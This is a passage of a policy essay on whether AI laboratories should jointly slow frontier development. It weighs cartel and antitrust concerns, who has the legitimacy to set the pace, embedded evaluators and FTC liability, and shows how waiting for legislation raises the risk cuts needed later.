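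That answer is a little too quick for AI, because the institution the laboratories could most easily create is a cartel, a group of companies that limit competition among themselves. A few companies with joint control over the most powerful technology in the world could do a lot of harm without intending to oppress anyone. But Wringe's reasoning still helps, because if a cartel would put people's rights at risk, the laboratories have a reason to promote a public regulator instead.

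The second principle might also seem too conservative, since antitrust law is an existing institution that people should support. Wringe replies that the principle applies only to institutions that enable a group to meet its obligations. If antitrust law prevents the laboratories from meeting theirs, the first principle requires them to seek a change in the law, but it doesn't require them to ignore the law in the meantime.

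This conclusion doesn't depend on believing in group obligations. Lawford-Smith, who rejects them, also recommends forming groups with procedures in advance, and Kahn counts pressuring a government as a way to meet a duty to get organized.

### Who should set the pace

Even a lawful agreement could be objectionable if the companies wrote it. Karpf argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that Anthropic can revise them when they get in its way. In February, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, which gives some support to his second claim.

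Karpf's best example is the plan for embedded evaluators. Supervisors can work inside banks because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator inside Anthropic would have no such power. If the evaluators earn as much as the company's own engineers, the money will probably come from its investors. If they earn a fifth as much, they will eventually apply for jobs there. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that was supposed to check Enron's books before the company collapsed in 2001.

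Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the request for an exemption "a ruse". The motive is hard to establish, because companies would ask for permission to slow down whether they sincerely feared a catastrophe or wanted to protect their lead. The content of a proposal is therefore better evidence of motive than speeches about it. A company is easier to believe when it supports a rule that would end its lead than when it asks every rival to adopt its existing practices.

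The objection would have some force even if every chief executive were unselfish. Slower progress might delay a medicine or make a useful service more expensive, and the people who would have to wait should have a say. A company may take fewer risks with its own products, but it has no authority to decide how long everyone else should wait for the benefits of AI.

But the laboratories also decide for everyone when they race. The public didn't choose the present speed of AI development, and people who would prefer slower development and lower risk can't get that by switching to another chatbot. So the legitimacy objection applies to the race as well as to a private agreement to end it. It supports letting a public body decide, and it implies that the laboratories have a duty to accept limits they didn't design.

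Airlines compete on fares and punctuality, but they don't negotiate with each other over how many crashes to allow. Nick Reese, a former Homeland Security official whom Huamani and Chan quote, suggests judging success in AI as people judge it for airlines, by whether they run on time and avoid crashes.

Public limits could also answer part of Ferguson's objection. If a rule applied only to the most capable systems, a start-up with a modest product wouldn't have to pay for an expensive audit. Slowing the leading companies might even help smaller ones catch up. The rule is more likely to shield the leading companies from competition if they write it themselves, since they could choose requirements that only they already meet.

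Karpf also mentions former FTC chair Lina Khan's argument that the agency could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm. The FTC may be moving that way. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reported the day after the accord that the agency would investigate OpenAI and Anthropic. Liability can make companies more careful about ordinary harms, but it is a poor substitute for a limit on catastrophic risk, because a global catastrophe might leave nobody to sue and no company could pay for the damage.

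### The cost of waiting for government

Even if only a government should set the limit, the laboratories have reason to act before it does. Waiting uses up time in which they could reduce the risk, and it makes the later task harder.

Suppose the 3.9% risk in the five-laboratory example builds up evenly over the five years, at about 0.8% a year for all five together. The table shows how much each laboratory would have to cut its risk for the rest of the period to keep the five-year total at 2%.

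| When the cuts begin | Risk already taken | Cut needed for the rest of the period |
|---|---|---|
| At once | None | 50% |
| After one year | 0.8% | 62% |
| After two years | 1.6% | 83% |
| After two and a half years | Just under 2% | 99% |

If Congress took two and a half years to pass a law, the laboratories would have to stop almost completely to stay within the ceiling. If a new five-year ceiling began after every delay, on the grounds that the risk from the earlier years had passed, the laboratories could wait forever without formally exceeding it.

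The laboratories should still wait for permission before signing a speed limit that is likely to be illegal. Meanwhile, they can cut their own risk where this helps, share safety findings, give evaluators access and publish estimates of the total risk. Although Hanley and Rao are suspicious of the exemption, they also want properly structured safety talks until Washington provides better leadership.

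The laboratories could also change their conditional commitment so that it takes effect only when all five have signed and the law allows it. A company could abuse the extra condition by signing and then quietly lobbying against the change in the law, so each signatory should also promise to support that change publicly.

Lawyers would need to check even this draft, because the FTC has sometimes acted against companies for inviting a rival to fix prices, although the rival never agreed. A laboratory would probably be safer sending its draft to Congress and the Justice Department than to the other four laboratories.
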